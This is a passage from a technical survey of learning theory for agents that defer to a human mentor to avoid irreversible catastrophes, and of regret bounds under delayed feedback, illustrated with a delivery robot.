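The mentor appears in that proof only at the end of step 4. This suggests that when a random deferral goes unanswered, the agent could follow its pessimistic policy and keep the same safety bound, though Cohen and Hutter do not state this result. The first three steps don't depend on who chooses the actions, and the second holds under any policy. When the pessimistic value is above zero, the policy the agent would follow alone doesn't cause $E$.

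The agent would lose its guarantee of performance. The proof that it catches up with the mentor requires that, as long as the mentor's policy looks better, the agent keeps deferring with a probability above some fixed positive number. It learns what that policy leads to by watching the mentor act. If nobody answers, the robot in the example stays on the pavement and gathers no evidence about the park. It may keep earning 0.7 where its operator would earn 0.9, and in other environments the gap could be far larger.

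Under the zero condition, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily and could pick the action that causes the catastrophe. The proof doesn't cover an agent that acts alone at that point. It would still hold if the agent had an action that the designer knew could not cause $E$, because the last step only requires that whoever acts there doesn't cause it. The agent can't use its world-models to identify such an action, since waiting also has a worst-case value of zero.

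Cohen and Hutter show that the zero condition occurs only finitely often, assuming that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number, so that models predicting zero reward keep turning out wrong. The same reasoning seems to cover a robot that waits for a silent mentor, provided it still receives at least that much reward while it waits. The pessimistic value would eventually rise above zero and the robot could act alone again, although the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes. The robot may well then prefer to keep waiting, because that is what it has evidence about.

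### A successor with rates

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified this design and gave it finite bounds. Their agent takes an ordinary average over its world-models. It is cautious because some of those models allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new.

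A moment counts as novel if a short program that reads the history as it unfolds would stop exactly there. "Stop the first time the robot enters a tunnel" is such a program. The history up to the tunnel is consistent with a model in which every later reward is $-L$, and the agent starts with substantial belief in simple models. If $L$ is large enough, these models lower the agent's expected value to $-1$ or below, and a mentor then takes over for one step. The agent also hands control to the mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for a period whose length grows with $\log t$.

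Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event if $L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and $C$ is a constant. They also bound the expected number of steps on which the value is at or below the threshold:

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

With $L=1000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and an initial belief of one in a million, the bound is about 1.4 million steps, or 38 hours at ten decisions a second. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required $L$, and so the bound.

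The random handovers become rare only slowly. With the same $\gamma$, by step one million each stretch of mentor control lasts about 230 steps and the gap between stretches averages about 100, so the mentor is in control roughly 70% of the time. By step one trillion, the mentor is in control about 4% of the time.

Here too, a silent mentor affects the two kinds of handover differently, although this again comes from reading the proofs. The safety proof doesn't use the random handovers, so the agent could skip them and lose only its guarantee of performing as well as its best mentor. It can't skip the handovers at the threshold, but the bound on them holds for any policy under which real rewards stay at zero or above, so it would also limit the expected time that a robot spends waiting for a silent operator.

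The mentor in this design can also be a trusted AI policy, and the design accepts any mentor at the threshold. An on-board routine for pulling over could therefore count as a mentor, and the published theorem would cover it without changes. But the designers would have to trust that routine in all novel situations, which are the ones they know least about.

### Delegating until an action is certified

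Kosoy's agent needs the mentor, whom she calls the advisor, mainly for evidence about which actions are safe. It holds a finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds and how the advisor behaves.

The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with a probability above some $\epsilon$. It doesn't have to be good at the task, and it can pick at random in states where every action is harmless. Even so, Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, not the advisor's.

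Each round of the algorithm goes like this:

1. At the start of every interval of $T$ rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its beliefs. It plans to follow that hypothesis's optimal policy for the interval.
2. Before each action, it checks every surviving hypothesis. The action passes if, under all of them, the advisor would take it with some positive probability.
3. If the action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates, and the advisor acts.
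4. The agent updates its beliefs and discards every hypothesis whose share has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.
5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it looks through all the actions for one that passes the test and takes that until the interval ends. If no action passes, it delegates.

The test works because a sane advisor never takes a ruinous action. If the true hypothesis is among the survivors, any action that the advisor sometimes takes under every surviving hypothesis is also sometimes taken by the real advisor, so it is safe. The chance that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most about $\eta N$.

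The agent delegates when its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, and watching the advisor helps it narrow them down. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least order $\eta\epsilon$ on average. The uncertainty starts at $\ln N$, so the agent delegates on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$ times.

The best settings make $\eta$ shrink like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The regret, scaled so that the worst possible value is 1, is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1-\gamma=10^{-8}$, the agent plans about 100 million steps ahead, or about four months at ten decisions a second. With every other factor set to one, the regret is 0.01 and the agent delegates about 100 times.

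The other factors matter a lot, however. The regret bound also contains

$$\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}+|\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how much a recoverable error can cost. Ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\bar t=9$ make this factor 134. The bound on regret becomes 1.3, which is no guarantee at all. To bring it back to 0.01, the agent would have to plan about 100 million years ahead.

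### When no action passes the test

At the end of step 5, every action has failed the check under at least one surviving hypothesis, so the agent can only delegate. This happens with the two unmarked ramps. The operator takes only the left ramp under one hypothesis and only the right under the other, so neither ramp passes. If the operator doesn't respond, the algorithm specifies no action.

Delegation in step 3 may be avoidable, because the agent delegates after one particular action fails, without checking the others. A modified agent could run the search from step 5 whenever the advisor doesn't answer and take any action that passes. By the same argument as before, that action would be safe as long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. Kosoy doesn't analyse this variant, and her regret bound wouldn't carry over to it. An unanswered delegation provides no evidence about the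 advisor, so the agent may keep trying to delegate round after round, and the limit on the number of delegations no longer applies.

Waiting has to pass the same test as any other action. If every hypothesis allows that the operator might stay put at the top of the ramps, then staying put is certified and the robot can wait there safely. Waiting on a tram line would fail the test, because a sane advisor doesn't wait where doing so destroys long-term value.

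### Imitators, and learners that request information

An imitator depends on its mentor more heavily than either of these agents. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that pursues no rewards. It tries to choose each action with the same probability as a human demonstrator would, in environments that may never repeat or restart. Its queries quickly become rare, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its training never ends. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, it does not act when it is too uncertain about what the human would do. If the human doesn't answer, it has no pessimistic policy or certified action to fall back on.

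*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) studies a learner that can request additional information, including how much information the learner needs and when to use it. If none of its requests are answered, the learner faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

The table compares the three agents that can sometimes act alone. Its second and fourth columns are interpretations of the proofs, not published theorems.

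| Agent | Unanswered requests it can survive | Requests it needs answered | What silence costs even when the agent stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Random deferrals | Those made when every policy has a worst-case value of zero | The guarantee of doing as well as the mentor |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Random handovers | Those made when expected value is at or below $-1$ | The guarantee of doing as well as the best mentor |
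| Kosoy | Delegations where some other action passes the test | Those where no action passes | The regret bound and the limit on delegations |

### The truth has to be among the hypotheses

The guarantees for all three agents hold only if the true world is one of the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter can make this nearly certain by including every world-model that a computer could simulate, but then the agent can't compute its beliefs in practical time. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent isn't computable at all. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate this kind of reasoning well enough for existing training methods to build something similar, and say that experiments will have to show whether the balance between safety and performance suits real tasks.

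Kosoy's algorithm is an explicit program, but it works only for finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions, and its regret bound grows like $N^{3/2}$. It doesn't require distances between states, so it avoids exponential dependence on dimension. Plaut and colleagues object that computing its beliefs is intractable without strong assumptions.

A missing hypothesis can do harm even when the mentor is always available. Suppose an operator would never cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed, but all ten of the robot's hypotheses assign some probability to the operator crossing there. Crossing therefore passes the test, and the robot crosses without asking the operator.

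## What delayed feedback costs when every error is recoverable

If the delivery robot passes a parked van on the wrong side, it loses a few seconds. Most theory about late feedback concerns errors like this one. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a minute the robot wastes. Regret here is the robot's total loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight, rather than the mentor's. The robot receives feedback on its action at step $t$ at the end of step $t+D$, so with $D=0$ it knows the result before it acts again.

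With full-information feedback, the robot learns the loss that every action would have incurred. An operator who names the correct side of the van gives full information if a wrong choice always has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. With bandit feedback, the robot learns only the loss of the action it took, for example from a timer.

### Copies of the learner in rotation

Suppose the delay is nine steps. When the robot acts at step 11, its latest feedback is about step 1. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, dealt with this by splitting the run among several copies of an ordinary learner. With $D=9$ there are ten copies. One acts at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on, the next at steps 2, 12, 22, and each has its feedback by the time its turn comes round again. No copy ever experiences a delay. If the ordinary learner's regret over $T$ steps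 is at most $f(T)$, the regret of all the copies together is at most

$$(D+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{T}{D+1}\right)$$

If $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$ and $T=10{,}000$, the regret without delay is at most 100. With a delay of nine, each of the ten copies acts on 1,000 steps and has regret of at most about 31.6, so the total is at most about 316. The bound on average regret per step rises from 0.01 to about 0.032, but it still goes to zero as the run gets longer.

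The multiplier here is $\sqrt{10}$, but it depends on how fast the ordinary learner's regret grows. For $f(T)=T^{2/3}$, it would be only about 2.2. The learner that looks for the operator's tram threshold among 16 candidates makes at most four mistakes, however long it runs. For a learner like that, the multiplier is 10, because each copy may have to make all four mistakes.

Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that with full information no method has a better worst case, even though the copies never share what they have learned. This is because an opponent can keep the losses fixed for ten steps and then choose new ones. Feedback on the first step of each block arrives only as the block ends, so the robot goes through all ten steps without feedback on that block's losses. It is in effect playing 1,000 rounds with losses ten times as large, and $10\sqrt{1000}$ is again about 316.

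### BOLD, for delays that vary

Rotation needs a constant delay that the designer knows. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, removed that requirement with an algorithm called BOLD (Black-box Online Learning under Delayed feedback). A copy is busy while it waits for feedback on its last action, and free otherwise. BOLD starts with one free copy, and each step $t$ goes like this:

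1. The robot observes its state.
2. BOLD picks a free copy, or creates a new one if every existing copy is busy.
3. The robot takes the action that this copy recommends, and the copy becomes busy.
4. Feedback arrives for some earlier steps, possibly several or none, with a time stamp on each.
5. BOLD passes each piece of feedback to the copy that acted at the stamped step. That copy updates itself and becomes free.

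Here is a run of six steps with uneven delays:

| Step | Delay of its feedback | Answers outstanding when the robot acts | Copy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | A (new) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | B (new) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | C (new) |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | C |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | C |

The robot never needs more than three copies, although one answer takes five steps. Write $G^*$ for the largest number of answers outstanding at any moment when the robot acts, here two. The proof of BOLD's bound is short:

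1. BOLD creates a copy only when all the others are busy, so it creates exactly $M=G^*+1$.
2. Copy $j$ acts on some number $T_j$ of the steps and always has its feedback before it acts again. Its regret on those steps is therefore at most $f(T_j)$.
3. The total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because one policy for the whole run can't do better than a separate best policy for each copy's steps.
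4. The function $f$ is concave, so the sum of the $f(T_j)$ is largest when every copy acts equally often. The total is at most $M f(T/M)$.

With a constant delay, $G^*$ equals $D$, and the bound is the same as for rotation. Joulani and colleagues assume that the delays don't depend on the robot's actions. An operator who takes longer to judge left turns than right ones would violate this assumption.

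Individual delays can be very long without much harm. If they are independent draws from one distribution with mean $m$, Joulani and colleagues show that $G^*$ is on average at most $m+2\ln T+\sqrt{4m\ln T}+1$. With a mean of nine and 10,000 steps, this limit is about 47, which raises the bound on regret from 316 to 690. For unbounded delays, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) proves a weaker guarantee, long-run convergence in a stochastic setting.

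### Why a steady world is so much cheaper

BOLD's bound holds even if an opponent chooses every loss. Suppose instead that the losses are independent random draws, and that the average loss is 0.2 higher for passing on the left than on the right throughout the run. Joulani and colleagues have a much better method for this stochastic case. The robot keeps a queue of unused results for each action. When the learner picks "left" and the queue for "left" has a result, the robot gives that result to the learner and gets its next choice without moving. If the queue is empty, the robot goes left, and keeps doing so until a result for "left" comes in.

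Any result for "left" will do, because a draw from an hour ago has the same distribution as one from now. The learner therefore behaves exactly as it would without delay. The only cost is the extra times the robot goes left while the queue is empty, and there are at most as many of these as there are results for "left" outstanding at the peak. Summed over actions $a$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\mathbb{E}[R_T^{\text{no delay}}]+\sum_a\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[G^*_a]$$

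where $\Delta_a$ is how much worse $a$ is than the best action on average, and $G^*_a$ is the largest number of results for $a$ outstanding at once. With a delay of nine and a gap of 0.2, the extra regret is at most 1.8. Joulani and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for UCB1, a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. In this example UCB1's bound rises from 369 to 371.

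Delay does little harm here because old results stay valid. The robot is at most nine results short, and once it has a thousand, nine more would hardly change its estimates. But if an opponent can make old results misleading at any time, the delay harms the robot again in every block of ten steps.

When Joulani and colleagues drew this contrast, they had lower bounds confirming it only for the full-information setting. The designer doesn't always have to know which case applies. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) describes an algorithm that, for a fixed delay, is optimal up to constant factors when an opponent chooses the losses and close to optimal when the losses are random.

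### One learner that moves more slowly

BOLD has to store a copy of the learner for every outstanding answer. A single learner can achieve the same rate if it changes its predictions more slowly. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) explain why in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*. Their learner's prediction is a point in a convex set, such as the probability of going left. The learner updates this point whenever feedback arrives and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

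Number the pieces of feedback by order of arrival. For the $i$-th piece, let $f_i$ be the loss it concerns, $x_i$ the prediction that the robot acted on, and $z_i$ the learner's prediction just before this feedback arrived. For any fixed comparison $u$,

$$R_T\le\underbrace{\sum_i\big(f_i(z_i)-f_i(u)\big)}_{\text{regret without delay}}+\underbrace{G\sum_i\lVert z_i-x_i\rVert}_{\text{prediction drift}}$$

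where $G$ is the fastest rate at which a loss can change with the prediction. The proof adds and subtracts $f_i(z_i)$ in each term of the regret. Drift measures how far the learner moved between acting and hearing how the action went.

If each update moves the prediction by about $\eta$, the regret without delay is about $1/\eta+\eta T$. The drift for one piece of feedback is about $\eta$ times the number of updates that happened while it was outstanding. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that these numbers add up to the total delay $D_{\text{tot}}$, the sum of all the individual delays. The regret is therefore about $1/\eta+\eta(T+D_{\text{tot}})$, and the best choice of $\eta$ makes this proportional to

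$$\sqrt{T+D_{\text{tot}}}$$

For 10,000 steps with a delay of nine, that is about 316 again. The single learner reaches that figure with steps about a third as large as it would use without delay. It also doesn't need to know the delays in advance, because it can set $\eta$ from the number of answers outstanding at each update.

A learner can do better if it can guess the missing feedback. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (2026) derives a related formula for a learner that acts on such guesses and corrects them when the real feedback arrives. The formula multiplies each drift term by the error in the guess, so feedback that the learner guessed correctly adds no drift, however late it arrives.

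### Total delay, peak and silence

Besides the total delay and the peak number of outstanding answers, lateness can be measured by how many steps in a row pass without any feedback. According to Joulani and colleagues, Mesterharm showed that the average length of these stretches multiplies regret when an opponent picks the labels that a learner must predict, while the longest stretch only adds to regret in the stochastic case.

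The measures can differ widely. The table compares four patterns over 10,000 steps, with every constant in the bounds set to one and $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$ for BOLD.

| Pattern | Total delay | Peak outstanding | Longest silence | BOLD's bound | $\sqrt{T+D_{\text{tot}}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is nine steps late | 90,000 | 9 | 9 | 316 | 316 |
| The first answer never comes, the rest are immediate | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 141 | 141 |
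| The operator answers everything at the end of each 100 steps | 495,000 | 99 | 99 | 1,000 | 711 |
| The operator answers the first 1,000 questions together at step 1,000, then answers immediately | 499,500 | 999 | 999 | 3,162 | 714 |

The last two patterns have almost the same total delay, but the peak is ten times higher when all the delay comes at the start. A designer who knows only the average delay can therefore bound the regret of a single slow learner, but not the number of copies BOLD would need.

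The second row seems too pessimistic. One missing answer can hardly add 41 units to the robot's loss when each step adds at most one.

### Feedback on one action only

With bandit feedback, the robot also has to try actions to find out what they cost. If it has $K$ actions to choose from, the best possible rate against an opponent is

$$\sqrt{TK}+\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}\log K}$$

up to a constant factor. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, were the first to achieve it, with regret of at most $4\sqrt{TK}+\sqrt{8D_{\text{tot}}\log K}$. For four ways round an obstacle, 10,000 steps and a delay of nine, the bound rises from 800 without delay to about 1,800.

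The number of actions $K$ multiplies $T$ but affects the delay term only through its logarithm. Zimmert and Seldin explain this through the lower bound, which Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had proved for constant delays. The term $\sqrt{TK}$ is regret that a bandit learner can't avoid even without delay. The other term comes from grouping the steps into batches of length $D$ and showing the learner the loss of every action at the end of each batch. This leaves a full-information game with $T/D$ rounds and losses up to $D$, whose regret is about $D\sqrt{(T/D)\log K}$, or $\sqrt{DT\log K}$. Delay therefore adds regret even when the learner eventually sees the loss of every action.

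*Prudent-Banker* (2026), which studies bandit learners that must stay safe relative to a baseline, shows how a batched learner can imitate a delayed one with exactly the same regret. For delays that can be imitated this way, anything impossible for batched learners is therefore also impossible for delayed ones.

Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm sets its learning rate by counting the outstanding answers at every step and adding up the counts. An answer that is five steps late is outstanding on five steps, so the counts add up to the total delay. In the six-step run above, both sums are eight. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (György and Joulani, 2020) obtains nearly the same regret rate with a simpler algorithm, which also uses only information that the learner has when it acts.

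### Answers that are not worth waiting for

A few extremely late answers can dominate the total delay. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, proposed ignoring them. Their wrapper, Skipper, throws away any feedback that is later than some threshold. A step without feedback can add at most 1 to the regret, because no loss exceeds 1. If $S$ is the set of skipped steps, the bound becomes roughly

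$$\sqrt{TK}+|S|+\sqrt{D_{\text{rest}}\log K}$$

where $D_{\text{rest}}$ is the total delay of all the other steps. The missing answer in the table above now costs 1 instead of 41.

Thune and colleagues give an example where skipping changes the rate at which regret grows. Suppose feedback on the first 100 of 10,000 steps arrives at the end, and all other feedback is immediate. The total delay is about a million, so its square root is about 1,000. Skipping those 100 steps adds at most 100 to the regret. For longer runs of this kind, the regret over $T$ steps grows like $T^{1/2}$ with skipping and like $T^{3/4}$ without it.

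Thune and colleagues can choose the threshold automatically only if they know each delay before the robot acts. This is realistic for a laboratory that knows its own backlog, or an operator's console that shows the waiting time. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm doesn't need this knowledge. When it sets the learning rate, it counts a missing answer as outstanding for at most $\sqrt{\tilde D/\log K}$ steps, where $\tilde D$ is the total delay counted so far and $K$ is the number of actions. With four actions and a steady delay of nine, this limit reaches about 255 steps by the end of the run. Waiting beyond the limit doesn't affect the learning rate, and the robot still learns from the answer if it arrives.

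A robot that can't tell a late answer from a lost one can wait up to a limit that grows with the delays it has already seen, then skip that step. Its regret stays within a constant factor of what it would have been if the robot had known from the start which steps to skip. The 2022 best-of-both-worlds paper proves a lower bound that matches the regret skipping achieves.

Ryabchenko and colleagues also combine skipping with their reduction, and their bounds improve on earlier ones even without skipping. Suppose a robot tunes one continuous setting, such as its speed, and sees only a score for each trial. If one score in a run of 10,000 trials never arrives, the best earlier delay term for this problem is about 464, and theirs is 100. Learning from single scores is slow even without delays, which adds about 1,000 to the bound over the same run.

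### Related actions, and comparisons instead of scores

The bandit results above treat each action separately. In a linear bandit, every action has a list of $n$ features, such as speed and distance from the kerb, and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Feedback on one action then helps the robot estimate all the others. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, asked whether this sharing increases the extra loss caused by delay.

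If the delay is unrelated to the loss, it adds regret of about the largest mean delay of any action, regardless of the number of features. The best earlier bound was of order $n^{3/2}$ times the mean delay, where $n$ is the number of features. With ten features and a mean delay of nine, that is about 285 instead of 9.

Delay can add more regret when bad outcomes take longer to report. An operator can approve a smooth pass at a glance, but may have to rewatch the video after a scrape. Early feedback is then too favourable, and in a linear bandit the bias spreads to the estimates for other actions. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that the delay term must then grow with $\sqrt{n}$, though it doesn't when the robot learns about each action separately. If the delay is exactly proportional to the loss, the extra regret can be as large as the longest possible delay, even when feedback on the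 best action is immediate.

In a Lipschitz bandit the robot chooses from a continuum of actions, and similar actions have similar rewards. This resembles local generalization, but applies to actions instead of states. Liu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays*, prove a regret bound of

$$T^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)}+\sqrt{D_{\text{tot}}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The zooming dimension $d_z$ measures how many actions are nearly as good as the best one. For 10,000 steps with a delay of nine, the cost of learning is 464 if $d_z=1$ and 1,585 if $d_z=3$, while the delay adds 300 in both cases. The bound covers any pattern of delays that doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour, for random rewards as well as rewards that an opponent fixes in advance. This generality may make it loose for random rewards and steady delays, where the extra cost in simpler problems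 is closer to 9 than to 300.

Sometimes the operator can't score an action but can say which of two is better. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, study comparisons that arrive within $M$ steps with probability $\rho$ and otherwise count as missing. Their algorithm weights each comparison that arrives by $1/\rho$. If half of them arrive, each counts twice to make up for the missing half.

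Their regret bound is the usual one multiplied by $M/\rho$, so the delay multiplies the bound even though the answers are random draws. This is only an upper bound, and the additive results for linear bandits suggest that it may be possible to improve it. The weights also require that the designer know $\rho$ and that it be the same for every comparison. If the operator leaves the difficult comparisons unanswered, giving the easy ones more weight doesn't replace the missing information.

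### Losses that are bounded and add up

None of these results limits how many answers may be outstanding at once. In all of them, the robot sees its current state on time and only the feedback is late. They also rely on losses that are bounded and add up. Skipper can ignore a step because the loss on that step is at most 1. Ryabchenko and colleagues require limits on how far apart two predictions can be and how fast the loss can change between them. Without those limits, the loss from one stale prediction could be more than the rest of the run could make up.

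Even theory that focuses on bad outcomes makes this assumption. *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures each action by its average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%, instead of over all cases. But it too assumes that losses have an upper limit and adds up the results over the run.

In these models, the robot's past errors also don't affect its future losses, so a wrong turn at step 50 changes nothing at step 51. In the adversarial models, the environment fixes the losses before the run begins, and in the stochastic ones it draws new losses independently at each step. If the robot acts as badly as possible for nine steps while it waits, it loses at most 9, which adds less than 0.001 to its average loss per step over 10,000 steps. It can make up the lost time on later deliveries. But if a tram destroys the robot during one of those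 nine steps, a loss of 1 for that step leaves out everything the robot would have earned afterwards.

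## What a late answer does to a catastrophe guarantee

No published theorem appears to cover a learning agent whose mentor answers late and whose errors can be irreversible. The bounds below are unpublished derivations that combine the catastrophe bounds of Plaut and colleagues with the delay bounds of Joulani and colleagues.

### The closest published results

*Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) studies a game between a controller and its environment. The controller sees the environment's moves only after a delay, and it loses permanently if play ever reaches an unsafe state. Unlike a learning agent, the controller knows all the rules in advance, so it has nothing to learn and no mentor to ask.

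A controller that can win with some delay can also win with any shorter one, but its tolerance can end abruptly. For every $n$ above 1, there is a game with a description about $n$ units long that the controller can win with a delay of $2^n$ but not with a delay of $2^n+2$. When $n=10$, the controller has a safe strategy for a delay of 1,024 but none for 1,026. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* and its longer version, *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023), show that deciding whether a controller can tolerate every delay is PSPACE-complete. All known methods for solving PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

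In one example, the environment lays down a coin and the controller must then lay down a coin showing the opposite side. If the controller sees the environment's coin first, it can always win. With any delay, it must choose before it sees the coin, so no strategy guarantees a win.

Other work lets the agent learn under delay but gives a weaker guarantee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) bounds the average loss of a supervised system after $t$ steps. A delay of at most $D$ adds only $D/(t+1)$ to that bound, which for $D=50$ is 0.005 after 10,000 steps. But over those steps this adds up to a loss of about 50, and the total doesn't shrink however long the system runs, so the bound offers no protection if the losses are chances of catastrophe.

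*Prudent-Banker* comes closer to a catastrophe guarantee. Its goal is nearly constant total regret relative to a trusted baseline policy, even with arbitrary delays. The paper calls the harm that builds up before feedback arrives a "hidden debt", but a catastrophe can't be repaired later the way a debt can be repaid. Nearly constant regret is also weaker than the subconstant regret that a catastrophe guarantee needs.

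### One step late is late enough

Let $D$ be the delay, so that the answer to a question asked at step $t$ arrives just before the robot acts at step $t+D$. The published proofs assume $D=0$. Now suppose $D=1$ and the delivery robot is back at the two unmarked ramps, one of which drops into a canal. The operator always knows which ramp is safe, but the robot is already rolling and can't stop to wait for the answer.

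Whatever the robot asks, it has no answer when it chooses, so it faces the Heaven or Hell problem as if it had no mentor. In at least one of the two possible worlds, its chance of survival is at most ½, while the operator would survive for certain. The robot's regret is therefore at least ½ for every horizon $T$, and no choice of settings can make it go to zero.

This differs from the earlier impossibility result of Plaut and colleagues for arbitrarily complicated mentor policies. An agent in that setting could still avoid catastrophe by asking at every step and copying the answers, but the robot on the ramps gains nothing by doing so. Its operator's policy is also simple, either "always left" or "always right". This set of two candidates has Littlestone dimension 1, and it satisfies local generalization for any $L$ because each candidate chooses the same action everywhere.

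Adding junctions lowers the robot's chance of survival. Suppose there are $N$ junctions, each at least $1/L$ from all the others, and a separate coin toss decides which side of each is fatal. The robot can't use local generalization to infer anything about one junction from the answer at another, because the bound it gives on the difference between their survival probabilities is at least 1, and probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The answer about the first junction is therefore useless when it arrives, because the robot is already at the second. Averaged over the coin tosses, the robot's chance of getting through is $2^{-N}$, so in at least one arrangement it is no higher than that. With ten junctions, it is below 0.1%.

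A delay of 1,000 steps gives the same bound as a delay of one, because in both cases the robot commits before the mentor answers. This assumes that the robot can ask only about the state it is in. If it could see the ramps from 1,000 steps away and ask about them then, a delay of 1,000 would be harmless.

### A safe place to wait

A robot with brakes can wait without risk and without changing its situation. In Liaw and Plaut's model of learning without a mentor, the agent can similarly abstain for a reward of zero. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is far from anything familiar, because committing may be ruinous and abstaining gives up whatever reward was available. An agent that abstains in their model learns nothing about what it declined to do, but a robot with an outstanding question does learn something if it waits long enough.

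The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues changes only slightly. In an unfamiliar state, the robot asks the mentor, waits $D$ steps for the answer, then takes the mentor's action and records it. For now, we assume the mentor still answers the randomly timed questions promptly.

We can see the effect of waiting by comparing the robot with an imaginary twin whose operator answers at once. The robot goes through the same states and takes the same actions as its twin, with pauses in between. When the run ends at step $T$, the robot has completed only the first part of what its twin did, so it has made no mistake that its twin didn't also make, and the bound on catastrophe carries over. It loses at most 1 in reward for every step it spent waiting.

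With the published distance $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, about $T^{n/(n+1)}$ questions concern unfamiliar states in $n$ dimensions. The total waiting time is therefore about

$$D\,T^{\,n/(n+1)}$$

This is sublinear only if $D$ grows more slowly than $T^{1/(n+1)}$. For a run of a million steps, that threshold is 1,000 steps for $n=1$ and about 32 for $n=3$, which at ten decisions a second is 100 seconds and about three seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to look at the picture is fast enough for the one-dimensional problem but too slow for the three-dimensional one.

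The share of time spent waiting falls as the run gets longer, but much more slowly with $n=3$ than with $n=1$. With $D=50$, it reaches 10% after 250,000 steps, or seven hours, when $n=1$, and after about 200 years when $n=3$.

In the proof by Plaut and colleagues, the constants for a state space of diameter 1 and two possible actions multiply the number of urgent questions by about 3 for $n=1$ and 12 for $n=3$. This lowers the thresholds to about 330 steps for $n=1$ and fewer than three for $n=3$. The number of questions is a worst-case limit, so a robot on quiet streets might tolerate far longer delays.

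Delay should affect Kosoy's agent much less, because it has a finite list of hypotheses instead of a space to cover. If it plans 100 million steps ahead and every other factor in the bound is one, it delegates about 100 times. With a delay of 50 steps, it would wait 5,000 steps in total, which adds at most 0.00005 to a scaled regret of 0.01. This result also requires a waiting action that freezes the situation.

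### Late answers to the random questions

The robot has no reason to stop for the random questions, which it sends with probability $k/T$ at each step only to correct its predictor. With $n=1$, waiting 50 steps for an answer to each of the roughly 31,600 random questions in a million-step run would also take longer than the run itself.

If the robot keeps moving, its predictor learns late. BOLD, the scheme that runs several copies of a learner, shows roughly how much this matters:

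1. A copy of the predictor becomes busy only if the robot's coin calls for a question on a step where that copy proposed the action.
2. On average about $Dk/T$ random questions are outstanding, so the robot needs about $1+Dk/T$ copies.
3. If the Littlestone dimension of the candidate policies is $d$, each copy makes at most $d$ mistakes on the steps with questions.
4. As with prompt answers, each of those mistakes stands for $T/k$ mistakes in the whole run.

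The total number of mistakes is therefore at most about

$$\frac{T}{k}\left(1+\frac{Dk}{T}\right)d=\left(\frac{T}{k}+D\right)d$$

The right-hand side reflects how long the robot may keep making errors. The predictor has up to $d$ lessons to learn. For each one, the robot may repeat its error for about $T/k$ steps before it happens to ask, and for another $D$ steps before it gets an answer.

The familiarity test still limits the loss from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$ when answers to random questions arrive late. The delay adds $L\varepsilon Dd$ to the catastrophe bound. This term goes to zero only if $D$ grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$, which is $T^{1/(n+1)}$.

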